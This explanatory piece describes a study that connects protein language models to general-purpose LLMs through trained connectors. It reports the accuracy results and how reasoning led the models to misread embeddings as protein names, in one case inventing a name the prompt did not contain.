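Some developers, such as Evolla's, connect a protein language model to a model that answers in words. Golkar, Kovalic and Ho (2026), in *AI Mindmeld*, did this with three protein models and three general-purpose ones: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and the far larger Kimi K2.6. Their prompts contain a placeholder where the protein's name would normally go. At each of six layers $\ell$, a small connector converts the standardised embedding $z$ into a vector

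$$\delta_\ell = W_\ell z + b_\ell$$

and mixes it into the placeholder's activation. Training changes only the connector and leaves both models as they were.

The first stage of training fits each connector so that its output resembles the general-purpose model's activations when given the protein's name. The second stage uses questions and descriptions based on about 184,000 Swiss-Prot proteins. The researchers then asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a protein binds DNA, about proteins with less than 30% sequence identity to those used in training. On the kinds of question used in training, Kimi's average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93, depending on the protein model. On new kinds of question, a larger connector reached 0.88. Classifiers trained on the answers to those new questions reached 0.96 from the same embeddings, so the connected model was not using all the information in the embeddings.

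When the models reasoned before answering, they regularly treated the embedding as a name that the user had typed. In one case, the protein was parvalbumin beta, and the model "quoted" the prompt as if it contained that name. In another, the protein was a spider toxin, and the model wrote that the user was asking about "Biotin-16-XX", which is not a protein. Neither name was in the prompts. The model recovered the first from the embedding, which is impressive, but it made up the second and then treated it as part of the question.

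Reasoning lowered the average AUROC for all three general-purpose models. The researchers limited reasoning to 200 tokens and scored answers even when the model reached the limit before finishing, so unfinished reasoning could partly explain the drop. But when they gave Kimi the protein's true name in place of the embedding, reasoning raised its average AUROC by 0.03, so reasoning seems to help when the model has a correct name to work from.

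Golkar and colleagues suggest that the model converts the unfamiliar input into a familiar name, reasons mainly from that name and neglects the rest of the embedding. Two further tests show that this would lose information. First, they replaced the embedding with the name each model gave the protein, which lowered AUROC for all three models. Some of those names were presumably wrong, so the second test compared proteins with identical names in the database. The embeddings still helped the models distinguish the proteins' lineages and relative lengths, which the shared name could not do.

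These tests support the explanation without proving it. If it is right, reasoning should hurt accuracy most when the inferred name is wrong. The researchers could check this by scoring those cases separately. The connector's training may also contribute, since its first stage makes embeddings resemble names. The researchers tried descriptions as the target instead and got worse answers, but that comparison did not involve reasoning. Arc Institute takes a different approach with BioReason-Pro, which combines protein embeddings with the language model Qwen3 and uses reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning about function. This training might help a model make better use of an embedding as it reasons.

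Another useful test would be to inject the embedding of a protein whose residues have been shuffled and ask for its name. The control that Golkar and colleagues call "shuffled" instead substitutes the embedding of another protein. The embedding of a protein with shuffled residues would probably land in the junkyard, where a random neighbor score could flag it. The connector would still convert it into something resembling a protein name, and the general-purpose model might then describe that protein.
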